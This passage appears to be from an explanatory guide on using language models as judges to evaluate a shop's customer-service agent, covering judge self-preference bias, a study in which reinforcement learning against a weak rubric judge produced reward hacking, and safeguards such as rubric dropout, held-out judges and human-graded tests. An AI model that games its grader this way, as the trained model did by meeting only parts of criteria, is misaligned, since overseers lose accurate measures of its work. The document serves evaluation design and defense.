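With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two judges, there was almost no excess, so the problem doesn't arise with every pair. The measure can't identify which judge is biased, because it shows only that each judge favors its own students more than the other judge does. In a more informative test, on answers that people had compared, GPT-4 wrongly chose its students' answers over better ones 17.8 percentage points more often than it made the opposite mistake.

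The judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it has a conflict of interest would be useless. But a small program trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, which suggests that the students' training had left them with a recognizable style. After another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the excess for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. In the test with human comparisons, changing the judge's prompt didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set reduced the 17.8 points to 7.3.

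These students wrote single answers and didn't carry out tasks, so the effect may be larger or smaller for agents. The shop should still ask its vendor which models wrote the agent's training examples. The vendor may not know, since most model makers don't disclose their training data.

### Training against a judge

A model has the most opportunity to find a judge's weaknesses during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. An automated judge scored each answer against a list of criteria, and the model learned from the score. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers separately and took no part in the training.

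When GPT-4o mini was the training judge, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the stronger judges' scores rose much less and then leveled off. Among the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met, the share that all three stronger judges rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

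The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The refund rubric has such a criterion, which requires the customer to have accepted both the correct amount and the card. An agent trained on this rubric might learn to mention only the amount. Splitting the criterion in two might help, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. When the three stronger models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% penalized mistakes or unwanted content. The model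 had learned to meet the rubrics' criteria at the expense of qualities they barely covered.

This is only indirect evidence of how people would judge the answers, because the independent graders were also language models. They agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but no people graded the trained model's answers. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each main set-up, and they used single answers rather than agent runs. The study shows convincingly that training can exploit a weak judge, but it doesn't show how much worse people would find the results.

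Changing the training can reduce the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't keep working toward the same list. Hiding 30 to 50% of the criteria worked best. It raised the scores that a stronger judge gave the model by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another, and narrowed the gap between that judge's scores and the training judge's without closing it.

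Developers also need to know when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, even when the stronger judges' scores had started to fall. The researchers found a possible warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood peaked at about the same time as the stronger judges' scores. Tracking it could save a developer from grading every intermediate version, but it can't detect omissions in the rubric.

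### Keeping a measure out of development

The simplest safeguard is a second judge that nobody uses to build the agent. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trains with the model Doubao-mini and evaluates with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The shop could have a second judge grade 200 runs for about $164, and use the locked human grades to estimate that judge's error rates. If the first judge's score rises by eight points and the second's doesn't change, the agent has probably been fitted to the first judge.

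The second judge is useful only while it stays out of development. If the developer sees its score every week and keeps the versions that do well, she will gradually fit the agent to that judge too. The second judge should therefore grade only candidates for release, and someone other than the developer should hold its prompt. *Insider Knowledge* recommends testing systems on platforms where developers can't see the evaluation material. But outsiders can't inspect a secret prompt either, so the shop should keep a full record and publish it when retiring the judge.

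If both judges use the same rubric, they will probably miss the same omissions, as the three stronger models did when they graded with Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics. Choosing a judge from another company reduces the risk that it will favor a related model, but Kohli found that this doesn't make the judges' errors independent.

Dietz and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several models, excluding any model related to the system under test. This costs several times as much as one judge and requires knowing which models are related. It also makes it harder to compare two agents fairly. If the shop drops GPT from the panel for one agent and Claude for the other, different panels grade the two agents, and one panel may be more lenient. The shop would do better to exclude models related to either agent and use the remaining judges for both.

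Only a test graded by people can show whether all the judges have moved away from the human standard together. The shop could set aside customer requests that the developer never sees, run each release candidate on them, and have people grade 200 of the runs without any automated verdicts. This takes about 33 hours per candidate.

The shop should run the test rarely, both because of its cost and because choosing a version by its results makes those results less reliable. Suppose the shop tests five equally good versions, and people would pass 70% of each one's runs. With 200 grades per version, the highest score would average about 74% by luck alone. If the developer then uses the failures to improve the agent, the shop needs new requests for the next test.

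An occasional test in which people grade 200 runs of the old version and 200 of the new one detects only large problems, because the difference between the two pass rates has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The test could reveal that the judge's score rose by 15 points while the agent's work stayed the same, but it couldn't confirm an improvement of five points.

Human reviewers can miss the same things as the judge if they only fill in the same rubric. Before showing them the criteria, the shop should ask which of two conversations they would rather have had as a customer, and why. The agent's reassuring message can also mislead them as it does the judge, so they need to see the tool calls and the database record. If they fail many runs that the judge passes, the shop should hold back the release, read those runs, and give the judge the missing evidence or criterion before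 anyone uses it to improve the agent again.
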